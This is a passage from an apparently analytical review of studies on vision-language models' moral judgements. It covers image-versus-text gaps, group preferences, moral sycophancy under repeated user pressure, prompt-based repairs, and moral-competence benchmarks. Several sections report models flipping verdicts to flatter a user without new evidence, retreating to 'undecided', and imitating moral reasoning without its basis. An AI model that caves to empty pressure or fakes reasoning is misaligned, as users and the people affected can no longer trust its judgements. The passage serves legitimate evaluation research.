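An experiment with a video game comes close to the second of these conditions. *ABHBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on scenes from *Detroit: Become Human*, a game whose main characters are androids. In one scene, the model plays an android detective who can get information that would help protect people, but only by shooting another android. The researchers first posed the choice as text, then added the game's dialogue, its screenshots or both, and finally ran the scene as part of the game. The table shows the percentage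 of decisions to shoot for five of the models, rounded to whole numbers.

| Model | Text only | Text and dialogue | Text and images | Text, images and dialogue | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 87 | 64 | 40 | 18 | 0 |
| GLM-4.5V | 77 | 27 | 14 | 31 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 38 | 7 | 26 | 4 | 0 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 29 | 20 | 27 | 53 | 17 |

Nine of the 12 models shot significantly less often in the game than in the text version, by a lenient standard (p < 0.1). The other three had almost never chosen to shoot in the text version, so their rates had little room to fall. Adding images to a typed dilemma more than halved how often o3 and GLM-4.5V chose to shoot. Difficulty reading text from an image can't explain that drop, because the dilemma was still typed.

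Li and colleagues argue that images have more effect on larger models, which understand them better. Their results fit that claim only loosely. Dialogue alone affected GPT-4o as much as images did, and GLM-4.5V, which they class with the smaller models, responded strongly to images. The versions also contain different facts. Screenshots and dialogue add details about the victim and the person giving the order, so a changed decision may be a reasonable response to new information. The full game adds even more, including the model's record of earlier events. In the Moral Dilemma Simulation's terms, the difference between the text and the game is largely a context gap.

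Another test, *ValueGround* (Wang, Leiter and colleagues, 2026), uses pictures without printed words. It draws on 224 questions from the World Values Survey, an international poll, such as whether having children is a duty towards society. Image generators illustrated two opposing answers to each question. The two pictures show the same scene and people and differ mainly in the detail that expresses the answer. Given the name of a country, the model must choose the answer closer to the typical view there, either from the two written answers or from the two pictures.

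Across six models and 13 countries, average accuracy was 72.8 per cent with words and 62.6 per cent with pictures. Since guessing would score 50 per cent, the models lost nearly half of their advantage over chance. The gap narrowed to 7.7 points on the questions for which a model could correctly match each picture to its written answer. It was about 2 points for GPT-5.4 mini, 5 for Gemini 3 Flash and nearly 11 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

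Failure to recognise the pictures may still explain some of the remaining gap. The matching task gave the model both answers in words, which indicated what to look for, but in the main task it had to work out from the pictures alone what the choice was about. The test also measures knowledge of what people in a country tend to think. A model could correctly predict what most Kenyans or Germans say about children and duty without sharing either view. The gap therefore shows that knowledge about values transfers imperfectly to pictures, but it does not show whether a model's own values do too.

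These studies include newer models than the Moral Dilemma Simulation does, and some of them have smaller gaps. GPT-5-mini gave the same answer to typed and rendered questions 90.7 per cent of the time, compared with 71.3 per cent for the older GPT-4o-mini. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did slightly better with pictures than with descriptions in the tests by Yan and colleagues. But Claude Haiku 4.5, which was almost as consistent as GPT-5-mini on rendered text (90.3 per cent), had one of the largest gaps when the pictures contained only a scene. Reading words reliably from an image evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will apply what it knows to a scene without words. The newest models tested are mostly the small, cheap members of their families, so the results are weak evidence about the largest current models.

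### The comparison with fast and slow thinking

Yang and colleagues explain their results using dual-process theory, popularized by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, which holds that people have a fast, intuitive way of thinking and a slow, deliberate one. They suggest that pictures activate something like intuitive thinking in a VLM, while text encourages something like deliberate thinking.

This is an analogy, and nothing the experiment measured establishes more than that. Speed and effort are central to the human theory, but the model had to answer yes or no immediately in every condition, so it could not deliberate any more over a short text than over an image. The model wrote at length before deciding only in the description condition. The only evidence for two kinds of thinking is therefore the pattern of its decisions.

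That pattern only partly fits the psychologist Joshua Greene's theory of human moral judgment, which the researchers cite. In Greene's theory, fast emotional reactions make people refuse to harm somebody directly, and slow thinking allows them to weigh the number of lives. If pictures made models more intuitive in this sense, the number of lives should affect their answers less, and they should become more reluctant to use a person as a means. The number of lives did affect several models' answers less, but LLaMA and GPT-4o-mini became less reluctant to use a person as a means, and LLaVA agreed to almost everything.

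The android experiment looks more like the human pattern, since models that saw the potential victim usually became less willing to shoot. Together, the two results suggest that pictures don't consistently shift moral choices in one direction. The flat curves may have a simpler explanation that doesn't assume a second system of thought. The models may have made less use of the dilemma's details when these were in an image, and given their usual answer instead. Deciding between this explanation and the two-system one would require evidence about what happens inside the models.

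### Whether treating groups alike is a loss of values

When the dilemmas were presented as text, the models in the Moral Dilemma Simulation had clear preferences about whom to save. They strongly preferred humans to animals, and favoured the young over the old and civilians over criminals. They tended to favour women over men, the poor over the rich, the unhealthy over the healthy, and the less educated over the well educated. When the dilemmas were presented as images, nearly all of these preferences shrank towards zero. Yang and colleagues call this a degradation of social values.

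That description is fair for some of the preferences. In one of the lifeboat dilemmas, the choice is whether to throw two people into the water to save a sheep and a fox. A model that no longer distinguishes between people and animals there has lost a preference that it should keep under nearly every moral view.

Many ethicists think that a person's claim to be rescued should not depend on gender, wealth or education, and would welcome a model that ignored them. In 2017 Germany's ethics commission on automated driving similarly rejected any choice among potential accident victims by personal features such as age or gender. Opinion is more divided on age. Some philosophers hold that a child has a stronger claim because the child has had less of a life, and others regard this as discrimination against the old. On either view, a preference isn't right just because it is common, so its disappearance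 isn't necessarily a loss.

The result isn't enough to call the models fair either. A model can show no preference between groups because it gives their lives equal weight, but also because it answers at random or says yes to everything. With images, LLaVA chose to act in almost every case, so its answers could show almost no preference between groups. If a model valued people equally, its answers wouldn't depend on wealth or gender, but they would still depend on whether one person died or ten. With images, LLaMA's answers barely changed with the number of lives either, which looks more like ignoring the details of the case than like impartiality.

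The interaction experiment seems at first to contradict the finding that group preferences shrank. In it, the researchers trained a simpler program to imitate each model's decisions, then used a statistical method called SHAP to estimate how much three influences contributed to those decisions: the number of lives, the characters' features, and a general tendency to act or not. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the share from the characters' features rose from 58 per cent with descriptions to 95 per cent with images, while the share from the number of lives fell from about 22 per cent to under 5.

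Both findings can be true because the second is a share of a total, and an influence's share can grow while the influence itself shrinks. Suppose, with invented amounts, that the three influences add up to 100 units with descriptions, and that the characters' features contribute 58 of them. With images, the total might fall to 30 units, of which the characters' features contribute 28.5. Their share would then have risen from 58 to 95 per cent, although their influence had fallen by about half.

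The two experiments also treat opposite preferences differently. The first estimated an average preference that had a direction, so opposite preferences cancel out. The second averaged the size of each influence and ignored its direction. Suppose a model saves the woman when both people are doctors and the man when both are unemployed. Its average preference for women would be zero, but gender would affect all those decisions. This explanation fits a finding by Yang and colleagues that, with images, decisions depended more on combinations of features, such as gender together with profession, than on single features. For Qwen3-VL-32B, interactions between features of different characters roughly doubled in strength, from about 0.20 with descriptions to 0.40 with images.

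The experiments also used different cases. The first covered 23 dilemmas and included species and age, while the second covered only the trolley problem and varied skin colour, gender and profession. The 95 per cent share describes the imitating program, which could use many character features. If a model's decisions with images followed no clear rule, such a program could base its guesses on many of those features and make them look more important than they were.

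The researchers apply different standards to the two experiments. They describe a loss of values when group features have less influence and a growth in bias when group features have a larger share, so either result counts against images. A tester could avoid this by stating before the experiment which differences ought to matter. Few would object to including the difference between a person and a sheep, or to leaving out skin colour. Age and criminal record are disputed, so their effects should be reported separately, like those of any other disputed change to a case.

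## Keeping a moral judgement under pressure

A user who dislikes a model's verdict can say so and ask again. Suppose a VLM has condemned the adult in the kerb photograph. The user might reply only that the verdict is wrong, or point out a van at the left edge of the picture that the model missed.

A model is steadfast if it keeps its verdict when the pressure on it contains no reason to change, and stubborn if it keeps the verdict even after someone has given it a good reason. Both kinds of model would go on condemning the grip after a bare contradiction, but only the steadfast one would change its verdict once the user had pointed out the van. A test that uses only bare contradiction therefore can't distinguish them.

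Some replies fall in between. For example, the user might claim that the child had tried to run into the road a second before the photograph. This testimony is some evidence, but a parent who faces a penalty for the post has a motive to invent it. The model can't check the claim, so the best answer is probably that the grip was justified if the claim is true.

Moral sycophancy means giving up a moral verdict because the user disagrees, without new evidence. This definition assumes that disagreement is not itself evidence. Philosophers dispute this for people, and some hold that learning that an equally well-informed person disagrees with you should make you less confident. Even on that view, a user who repeats the same denial five times provides no more evidence than one who says it once.

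*Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested for sycophancy and stubbornness together, using text questions about facts. In the hardest version, a passage supported one answer, the user insisted on another, and the model had originally given a third. Qwen3.5-9B followed the passage in 44.0 per cent of these cases and the user in 22.5 per cent. In the remaining third, it kept its original answer or gave another. The researchers counted keeping the original answer as stubbornness, but they deliberately used passages that supported false answers, so a model could be counted as stubborn for keeping a correct answer.

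### Five alterations and 23 models

Liu and colleagues released their study in January 2026 and published it that July in the Findings of ACL 2026, a computational linguistics conference. They tested 23 open models, with 2 to 38 billion parameters, on the image-text pairs of MORALISE. The table gives the flip rate for each of their five alterations, averaged across all the models.

| Alteration | Flip rate (%) |
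|---|---|
| The model's answer begins with words that state the opposite verdict | 62.8 |
| The user rejects the verdict up to five times and demands the opposite one | 59.1 |
| The text adds an invented background | 42.5 |
| The picture has the same background printed on it | 24.7 |
| The picture has a tick or a cross in the corner | 12.5 |

The overall mean is 40.3 per cent, but this depends on the mix of alterations. The three text-based alterations average 54.8 per cent, and the two image-based ones average 18.6 per cent.

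The invented background gives the fairest comparison between text and image, because the words are the same in both versions. Typing the words as text changed far more verdicts than printing them on the image. Liu and colleagues suggest that VLMs give more weight to language than to what they see, but the difference could also arise if the models have difficulty reading the printed words. Some of the backgrounds may also give a good reason to change the verdict, but that applies to both versions.

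The tick or cross changed fewer than 1 per cent of LLaVA-v1.6-7B's verdicts. LLaVA is one of the older models that process too little of the picture for such cues to matter. When a user kept rejecting its verdicts, it changed about 97 per cent of them.

Larger models were not consistently better at keeping their judgements. Under repeated denial, flip rates fell from 51 per cent for the smallest InternVL3 model to 14 per cent for the largest, and from 69 to 17 per cent in the InternVL3.5 family. In the Qwen2.5-VL family, they rose with size from 72 to 88 per cent. The smallest Gemma 3 model flipped in 78 per cent of cases and the largest in 90 per cent. Liu and colleagues suggest that greater capability may make some models more sycophantic. Their Qwen3-VL results only partly fit this explanation, since the 2-billion-parameter model flipped most often (81 per cent) and the 8-billion-parameter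 model least often (56 per cent).

Newer models did not consistently do better either. Qwen3-VL-8B was steadier under denial than Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but InternVL3.5-8B was less steady than InternVL3-8B. The newest models in the study came out in October 2025, and none was commercial.

When a user repeatedly denied a model's verdict, most flips came in the first two rounds, even when the researchers extended the test to ten. Some models' flip rates may also have reached a ceiling. On 12 of the 13 moral topics, Qwen3-VL-2B flipped equally often whether a user denied its verdict or its answer began with the opposite one. Both kinds of pressure probably flipped the same cases, so its rates can't be used to tell which is stronger.

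### One round of disagreement about a picture

*Moral Sycophancy in Vision Language Models* (Rabby, Papon and colleagues, 2026) applied less pressure and gave the models less information. Each of 13 models saw a picture without a caption and judged whether the behaviour in it was morally wrong. The user then disagreed once, without new evidence, and the model answered again with a one-line justification. The pictures were 1,264 photographs from MORALISE and 600 generated images from MM-MoralBench.

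The eight open models changed their verdicts on 33.5 per cent of the photographs and 42.9 per cent of the generated images. The five commercial models averaged 7.3 and 16.4 per cent. One of these, Qwen-VL-Max, changed 47.8 per cent of its verdicts on generated images, which is closer to the open models' rate. Without it, the commercial averages fall to 4.7 and 8.6 per cent.

The user's tone made a large difference. When the user suggested another answer, three of four models changed none of their verdicts on 130 photographs, and Qwen2-VL-7B changed two. One of the three, LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B, had changed 40.9 per cent of its verdicts when the user firmly disagreed. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) reports a similar effect in text, where models changed their answers after 84.5 per cent of casual but confident rebuttals, whether or not the original answers were correct.

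Rabby and colleagues also firmly disagreed with four models' verdicts on 100 photographs of everyday scenes, and the models changed between 0 and 6 per cent of those verdicts. The researchers conclude that moral content makes models more likely to yield. But the models may have changed few verdicts on the everyday scenes because the answers were obvious, as with a photograph of people eating lunch. Testing photographs of obvious wrongdoing would help to separate the two explanations.

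The researchers describe the most common change as a shift from "morally right" to "morally wrong". These labels describe the behaviour in the picture, so a model that makes this shift has begun to condemn something it had accepted, not to approve of wrongdoing.

The published shares also depend on how often a model initially approved, since a model that rarely approves has few approvals to withdraw. The next table corrects for this by dividing the number of changes on photographs by the number of verdicts that could have changed in that direction.

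| Model | Approvals that became condemnations (%) | Condemnations that became approvals (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B | 100 | 34 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 95 | 1 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 82 | 10 |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 20 | 19 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 4 | 18 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 | 4 |

Qwen3-VL-32B is a real exception that shifts towards approval, but LLaVA is not. Rabby and colleagues list LLaVA as one because more of its changes went towards approval. However, it had condemned 89 per cent of the photographs at first, so it had far more condemnations than approvals to change, and it withdrew every one of its few approvals.

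A moderation company faces a different risk from each kind of reversal. If it used InternVL3.5-38B, a parent who protested that the kerb photograph was innocent would seldom get a condemnation reversed, but a neighbour with a grudge would usually get an approved photograph condemned by insisting that it showed abuse.

### Correcting errors and introducing them

Changing a verdict is an improvement if the verdict was wrong. Rabby and colleagues therefore calculate an error introduction rate, the share of initially correct verdicts that the model abandoned, and an error correction rate, the share of initially incorrect verdicts that it corrected. On the photographs, InternVL3.5-38B had an error introduction rate of 61.4 per cent and an error correction rate of 72.2 per cent. For Qwen-VL-Max, the rates were 17.0 and 49.8 per cent.

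A high correction rate does not show good judgement on its own, because a model that reversed every verdict would correct all its wrong verdicts but also abandon all its right ones. Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, therefore divide the rate of beneficial changes by the rate of harmful ones. InternVL3.5-38B scores 1.2 and Qwen-VL-Max scores 2.9, where a model equally likely to change a right verdict or a wrong one would score 1.0.

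Even a selective model can lose accuracy if most of its first answers were right. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, gives the break-even condition. If *a* is the model's initial accuracy, *c* its correction rate and *k* the rate at which it abandons correct answers, the change in accuracy is

Δ = (1 − *a*)*c* − *ak*

so disagreement helps only when *a* is below *c*/(*c* + *k*). For Qwen-VL-Max the threshold is about 75 per cent. Its initial accuracy, worked back from the published counts, was about 78 per cent, so disagreement lowered its accuracy by 2.5 points, a fall small enough to be chance. InternVL3.5-38B had an accuracy of 61 per cent against a threshold of 54, and lost 9 points.

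Disagreement often raised accuracy on the generated images. This is weak evidence of real correction, because most models scored below 50 per cent on them. In a balanced two-way test, guessing at random would raise such a score on average.

Some of the steadiest models rarely corrected themselves. GPT-4o mini abandoned 32 correct verdicts on the photographs and corrected 15 wrong ones. Rabby and colleagues see a trade-off between stability and the ability to adapt. But a model that rarely corrects itself isn't necessarily stubborn. The user gave no reason for changing any verdict, so a steadfast model would keep its wrong verdicts too. A test for stubbornness has to give the model a good reason to change its verdict, such as the van, and neither image study did.

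GPT-4o looks steadier than it was because the flip rate leaves out verdicts that became "undecided". Its flip rate on the photographs was the lowest of any model, 2.5 per cent, but its share of undecided answers rose from 22 to 45 per cent after the user disagreed. According to the published counts, it abandoned 264 correct verdicts, at least 27 per cent of those it started with. Only 32 of its verdicts switched between "morally wrong" and "not morally wrong", so at least 232 of the 264 became undecided. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), which classifies forms of sycophancy, separates reversing a sound position under pressure from avoiding a position by deferring to the user. GPT-4o's shift to "undecided" may be the second kind, although "undecided" is also a reasonable answer to a photograph that leaves out the decisive facts.

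A challenge that gives no reason can still be useful if it makes a model check its answer, but the model needs a long enough reply to do so. Lee asked small text-only models factual questions, challenged each answer without giving a reason, and varied how long the reply could be. With at most 96 tokens, Qwen3-4B corrected 12.3 per cent of its wrong answers and abandoned 8.4 per cent of its right ones. With 1,024 tokens it corrected 43.2 per cent and abandoned 13.6 per cent, so the challenge now raised its accuracy by 5.7 points. Liu and colleagues allowed only one letter, and Rabby and colleagues allowed a letter and one line, so both may have underestimated how well the models could correct themselves.

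It isn't clear that more room to reason would help with moral questions. Kim and Flanigan gave nine models text questions and told them that experts or a majority favoured a particular answer. The ratio of beneficial changes (towards the labelled answer) to harmful ones (away from it) averaged 1.58 on factual questions but 1.04 on moral questions. Asking for brief reasoning raised harmful changes on the moral questions from 37.1 to 50.7 per cent and beneficial ones from 36.8 to 51.0. But before any pressure, the models agreed with the moral labels only 50.3 per cent of the time, no better than guessing between two options. If a model's first answers are unrelated to the labels, pressure towards the label and pressure away from it should work about equally well. The ratio may therefore show only that the models could not answer the moral questions correctly in that form.

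### Conflicting rankings of the same models

Of the three models that appear in both image studies, the one that reversed its judgement most often in the first study did so least often in the second. The table shows how often each model reversed its judgement on MORALISE cases after a user disagreed.

| Model | One round, picture only (%) | Up to five rounds, text included (%) |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-38B | 65.6 | 15–19 |
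| Qwen3-VL-2B | 27.0 | 77–84 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 6.2 | 55–57 |

The number of rounds can explain part of this. Liu and colleagues count a flip in any round, so each extra round gives the model another chance to flip. That would raise the flip rates of the two Qwen models, but it can't explain why InternVL3.5-38B flipped less often with more rounds.

InternVL may have needed a written description to keep its judgements stable. Many of the cases in the longer test included a written statement of what had happened. Given only photographs, the model first judged 77 per cent of the scenes acceptable, although about half were labelled morally wrong. After one disagreement, it judged 83 per cent morally wrong. Its first verdicts on the photographs seem to have had little basis.

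The tests also differed in what the user demanded. In the longer test the user named the verdict the model had to give, while in the shorter one the user only disagreed. Liu and colleagues publish a sample instruction in which the user demands approval. If most of the denials in their test took that form, they mainly tested whether InternVL would give up its condemnations, which it rarely did in the other study either.

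Qwen3-VL-2B's low flip rate in the shorter test, 27 per cent, is misleading. After the disagreement, the model condemned 97 per cent of the photographs, whatever they showed. It had approved of only 28 per cent at first, so condemning every photograph would have changed only 28 per cent of its answers. When the user dictated an answer, the model usually complied.

No single score can therefore rank these models by stability. A developer could call InternVL3.5-38B one of the steadiest open models or the least steady, depending on the test. To be useful, a score has to come with the number of rounds, the form of the case and what the user demanded, and it should have separate figures for approvals and condemnations. A tester could find out which difference matters by running the same models through all eight combinations of one or five rounds, text or no text, and a dictated or an open demand.

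The studies agree that, among open models, verdicts about harm were the least likely to flip under disagreement and verdicts about reciprocity the most likely. Both studies used MORALISE, so this pattern may reflect its cases more than the models' values, since a photograph seldom shows the earlier favour that somebody failed to return. The commercial models did not share the pattern. They flipped on 10.9 per cent of harm cases, above their overall average of 7.3 per cent.

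### No value, or a stronger tendency to defer

A model that abandons a moral judgement under pressure from a user may never have based it on a value, or it may have a value but a stronger tendency to defer to the user.

If no value lay behind a model's verdicts, the least certain ones should change most easily, and to some extent they do. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that, on Reddit dilemmas, a model's consistency across identical reruns predicted how often edits would change its verdict, with correlations between 0.37 and 0.71 for the four models. But uncertainty isn't the whole explanation. Lee found that Qwen3-4B switched away from 11.3 per cent of the right answers to which it had assigned at least 90 per cent probability.

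A deferential model would withdraw an approval as readily as a condemnation. Qwen-VL-Max did so at similar rates on the photographs, 20 and 19 per cent. Qwen3-VL-2B gave up nearly all its approvals and almost none of its condemnations. Deference can't explain that difference, because the user disagreed with both kinds of verdict, and the model seems to have taken any objection as a reason to condemn.

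If deference only masks a value, the original verdict should return once the pressure is gone. Rabby and colleagues came close to testing this with a procedure that discards the conversation and asks the model about the picture again. InternVL3.5-38B changed 65.6 per cent of its verdicts on the photographs under disagreement, but with this procedure its final verdict differed from its original one on only 7.0 per cent. So its tendency to judge the pictures in a certain way survived outside the conversation. This doesn't make the tendency a good one, because a fixed habit of approving would also survive.

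How a model reasons may also affect whether it keeps its judgement. In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026), text models changed or modified their judgement in 41 of 60 persuasion attempts when their reasoning kept to one ethical framework, and in 53 of 60 when it moved between frameworks. If the verdicts did not depend on the reasoning, its consistency should have made no difference. But the experiment used only 40 pieces of reasoning and tried three kinds of persuasion on each, so the attempts were not independent.

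Deferring to the user is appropriate for some decisions, such as the tone of their own letter. It is harder to defend when it harms someone outside the conversation, such as the child at the kerb.

### Repairs by prompting

Both groups tried to make verdicts steadier without retraining. Liu and colleagues measured the share of changed verdicts that each of three prompts restored. The share was 21.6 per cent for a general reminder to follow safety policies, 31.1 per cent for a prompt to describe the input, look for manipulation and then judge, and 37.6 per cent for a prompt asking the model to review its answer against its ethical guidelines. If the best prompt worked equally well everywhere, it would lower the average flip rate from 40 per cent to about 25. The measure covers only verdicts that had already changed, so it doesn't show how many sound verdicts the same prompts would overturn.

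Rabby and colleagues tried two fixes. One is a prompt that tells the model to work through the action, the intent and the consequences, and to ignore disagreement unless the picture supports it. The other is the procedure that discards the conversation. It asks the model the question five more times, once reworded and four times with the picture slightly cropped, mirrored, rotated or sharpened in contrast, and takes a majority vote. The table gives flip rates in per cent.

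| Model and pictures | No repair | Step-by-step prompt | Five fresh votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B, photographs | 27.0 | 0.7 | 2.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B, generated images | 15.8 | 1.2 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, photographs | 6.2 | 6.3 | 3.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, generated images | 6.7 | 15.0 | 4.7 |
| InternVL3.5-38B, photographs | 65.6 | 13.7 | 7.0 |
| InternVL3.5-38B, generated images | 61.0 | 2.2 | 6.3 |

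The step-by-step prompt greatly helped the two unsteady models, but it more than doubled Qwen3-VL-8B's flip rate on generated images. *SWAY* (2026) reports a similar problem in text, where a plain instruction against sycophancy sometimes increased it.

The largest reductions in flip rate may also have made the models less able to correct wrong verdicts. A flip rate of 0.7 per cent on 1,264 photographs means about nine changed verdicts, so Qwen3-VL-2B can't have corrected more than about nine wrong ones. The voting procedure never passes the user's message to the model, so it blocks good reasons as well as empty pressure. If the user points out the van, the model doesn't receive the hint, and the cropped copy of the picture may even cut off the edge where the van is.

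Experiments with text questions also show that making models resist pressure can make them resist valid corrections. In tests by Kim and Flanigan, an instruction to judge independently of other people's opinions cut harmful changes on moral questions from 37.1 to 16.3 per cent, but it also cut beneficial changes from 36.8 to 17.2 per cent. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) reports that models fine-tuned against sycophancy accepted only 27.4 to 46.7 per cent of valid corrections.

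A model can be made to yield less to pressure while relying more on information. He et al. had the model mark which parts of the input were pressure and which were information, then weakened the internal influence of the pressure and strengthened that of the information. In the three-way conflict, Qwen3.5-9B then followed the user in 5.5 per cent of cases, down from 22.5, and the passage in 58.2 per cent, up from 44.0. Nobody has yet shown that this works for moral judgements about images.

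A model that keeps its verdict only with a reminder may still hold the value as its own, depending on how much the reminder supplies. Similarly, a doctor who consults a code of ethics before a hard decision may care about patients as much as one who doesn't. An instruction to look at the picture again leaves the verdict to the model, so a protective answer is evidence of a tendency that was already there. An instruction to approve of the grip in the picture would not produce such evidence, because it tells the model what verdict to give.

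A prompt that tells a model to ignore disagreement doesn't favour any verdict, but it would help the model keep a cruel verdict as well as a kind one. If the model keeps its verdict under this prompt, that shows it follows the instruction. Researchers have to test the content of its values separately.

Liu and colleagues infer from their low restoration rates that the models lack an adequate internal understanding of morality. The rates alone don't show this, since a prompt can also fail because the pressure is stronger or because a small model follows instructions poorly. Since a value belongs to a model as people use it, an operator who always includes the reminder may have a system with a stable value that the downloaded model lacks. The operator should then test that system with good reasons as well as empty ones. If it still condemns the grip after the user has pointed out the van, the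 reminder has stopped it from responding to good reasons.

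## Right verdicts for the right reasons

If a user points out the van and the model then approves of the grip, the new verdict is right, but the van may not be the reason for it. The model may approve of anything once a user objects. To predict its verdict on the next photograph, a tester needs to know what the last verdict depended on.

In *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (*Nature*, February 2026), Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues distinguish moral performance from moral competence. Moral performance is the ability to give morally appropriate answers, and moral competence is the ability to give them because of the morally relevant considerations. OKdiario's press report on the paper, *El gran problema no es que la IA mienta*, compares performance without competence to passing an exam by copying from a neighbour.

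*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a stronger sense of competence that also requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others, and holds that current language models lack it. The weaker sense is enough here, because a model can have a value without good motives.

### Why appropriate answers are not enough

A model can reproduce the form of moral reasoning without reasoning from the considerations it mentions. Haas and colleagues call this the facsimile problem. The model's training data probably include most published moral test questions, along with experts' commentary on them. Readers also can't reliably detect the imitation. In *A moral Turing test*, people distinguished human justifications from machine-written ones less than 75 per cent of the time, and they favoured the machine's justifications in especially difficult moral cases.

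A tester can check for imitation by using cases that training data rarely cover. In one case from the *Nature* paper, a father donates sperm to help his son have a child. This resembles incest on the surface but raises different moral considerations. A model that condemns it as incest may be reacting to words that usually appear near a taboo. Superficial changes can expose the same weakness. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers were highly sensitive to changes as small as renaming "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)".

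Testing is also difficult because many considerations bear on a single case, and how much each one matters depends on the others. In an interview with UAB Reporter (2026), Joshua May, a philosopher and co-author of the paper, gives the example of lying to a spouse. The lie is usually wrong, but not if it protects a surprise party, and the day of the week makes no difference. The researchers want test questions with many such details that a tester can change one at a time. In the kerb case, five details with two settings each, such as van or no van and parent or stranger, would produce 32 versions. With all 32, a tester could check whether the force of the grip affects the model's verdict less when a van is close, as it should.

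Reasonable people and whole cultures also differ about what is right, so competence can't mean reaching one approved verdict. Haas and colleagues don't think a clever test can remove this problem, and suggest an international effort to write evaluations for particular cultures. Models complicate this further because they can answer from several incompatible moral standpoints and may not have a settled one.

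The paper calls for both adversarial and confirmatory tests. An adversarial test is an attempt to refute the claim of competence. For example, a tester who suspects that a model condemns any adult holding a crying child could show it a photograph of a rescue in which the child is crying. A confirmatory test is meant to find positive evidence, such as verdicts that change when the danger changes. Adversarial tests can rule out only the shortcuts testers have thought of, and a model might pass a confirmatory test because it has learned the test's pattern, so neither kind is sufficient alone. May doubts that current systems are morally competent but thinks future ones might be.

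### Why competence predicts more than a good record

The basis of a model's verdicts matters for new cases. In an invented example, two models judge 100 photographs of adults gripping crying children, 95 of which show mistreatment. One model condemns the adult whenever the child is crying, so it is wrong only about the five pictures that don't show mistreatment. The other checks whether the grip protects the child, and misjudges five pictures. Both score 95 per cent.

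A company then connects both models to cameras at a busy crossing, where 60 of every 100 such pictures show a rescue. The model that relies on crying now scores 40 per cent, while the other should stay near 95 per cent, provided it can still detect the vans. The company could have foreseen this difference if it had known what the models' verdicts depended on, but not from their test scores alone.

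Defenders of current models can answer that a long and varied enough record is itself evidence of competence. Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* argues that models decide which requests to answer and which to deflect for millions of users, and that they could hardly do this so well without some capacity for moral reasoning. This is a fair point, because a crude shortcut would probably fail somewhere across so many varied cases. But if most of those requests were typed, the record provides little evidence about how models judge photographs.

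### Finding the relevant features without help

In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) tested six models on written cases that no longer single out the important facts. They asked each model to list the morally relevant features of a case, weigh them, explain why they matter, reach an overall judgement and say what further information would help. The models, which included GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are now old.

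The first experiment used 12 cases from published collections. Members of the public also answered the questions, and about 590 other people compared pairs of answers without being told to expect a machine. No model did significantly worse than the human respondents on any of the five tasks, and four models did significantly better at identifying the relevant features.

For the second experiment, the researchers took 12 cases from an unpublished collection, removed morally loaded language and buried the relevant facts among irrelevant ones. Three of the six models now did significantly worse than members of the public at identifying the relevant features. The researchers report each model's performance as a number β, with the human answers at zero. The chance that a judge prefers the model's answer to the human one is then

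*P* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−β))

For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, β fell from 0.14 to −0.35, so its chance of winning fell from about 53 to 41 per cent. For DeepSeek V3, the chance fell from 54 to 47 per cent. Both changes are reversals because they cross 50 per cent, but they are modest.

These results are also hard to attribute to the buried facts alone, because the new cases were less likely to be in the training data and most of the judges now lived in Britain instead of North America. The human side had an advantage in both experiments, because the researchers chose the best of several human answers to each case but used each model's first answer. Professional philosophers did no better than the public, which may mean that the judges were not very good at recognising moral skill. On average, 73 per cent of judges agreed on the better answer, but with roughly nine judges per comparison, random choices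 would produce an average majority of about 64 per cent.

In the 2026 study by Kilov and colleagues, newer models named mostly the same features with and without distractions, though the number they listed varied. But a model that overlooked the van in every version of the kerb case would also produce a stable list.

This kind of test is harder to make with photographs, because it is harder to remove a menacing expression from a face than to delete a loaded word from a sentence.

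Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar extend the criticism to the whole field in *Beyond Verdicts* (2026). They reviewed 69 papers and concluded that existing tests give too much weight to verdicts and to whether these match a supposed ground truth, usually human judgement. *Discerning What Matters* uses an analogy to explain what is wrong with that standard. A program that perfectly predicted people's answers to arithmetic questions would still be poor at arithmetic, because it would reproduce their mistakes, including those that come from believing that division always makes a number smaller.

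### A dispute over reasoning scores

*MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) grades a model's reasoning instead of its verdict. For each of 1,000 dilemmas, philosophers wrote a rubric, which is a weighted list of criteria for a good analysis. The model writes an analysis, and another model decides whether it meets each criterion. Strong models earned about 60 to 75 per cent of the marks, which Chiu, Lee and colleagues took as a sign that moral reasoning remains limited.

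Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, dispute this reading. (Lazar also co-wrote both sceptical papers above.) They point out that nobody had scored people's analyses against the rubrics, so 60 per cent might be better or worse than a person would do. They also had models write rubrics, as the philosophers had done. The table shows what share of the philosophers' points appeared in each model's rubric and in its ordinary analysis, for 100 dilemmas.

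| Model | Rubric (%) | Ordinary analysis (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0 | 70.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0 | 68.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6 | 71.9 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 86.2 | 53.5 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 85.7 | 54.1 |

All five models could name most of the considerations when asked for a list. But two small, old models did about as well as the most capable ones, and LLaMA beat Gemini. Either small models know nearly everything that matters in these dilemmas, or a long list of general points will match most rubrics whatever the dilemma. Scoring a rubric written for one dilemma against the philosophers' rubric for another would help decide between these explanations.

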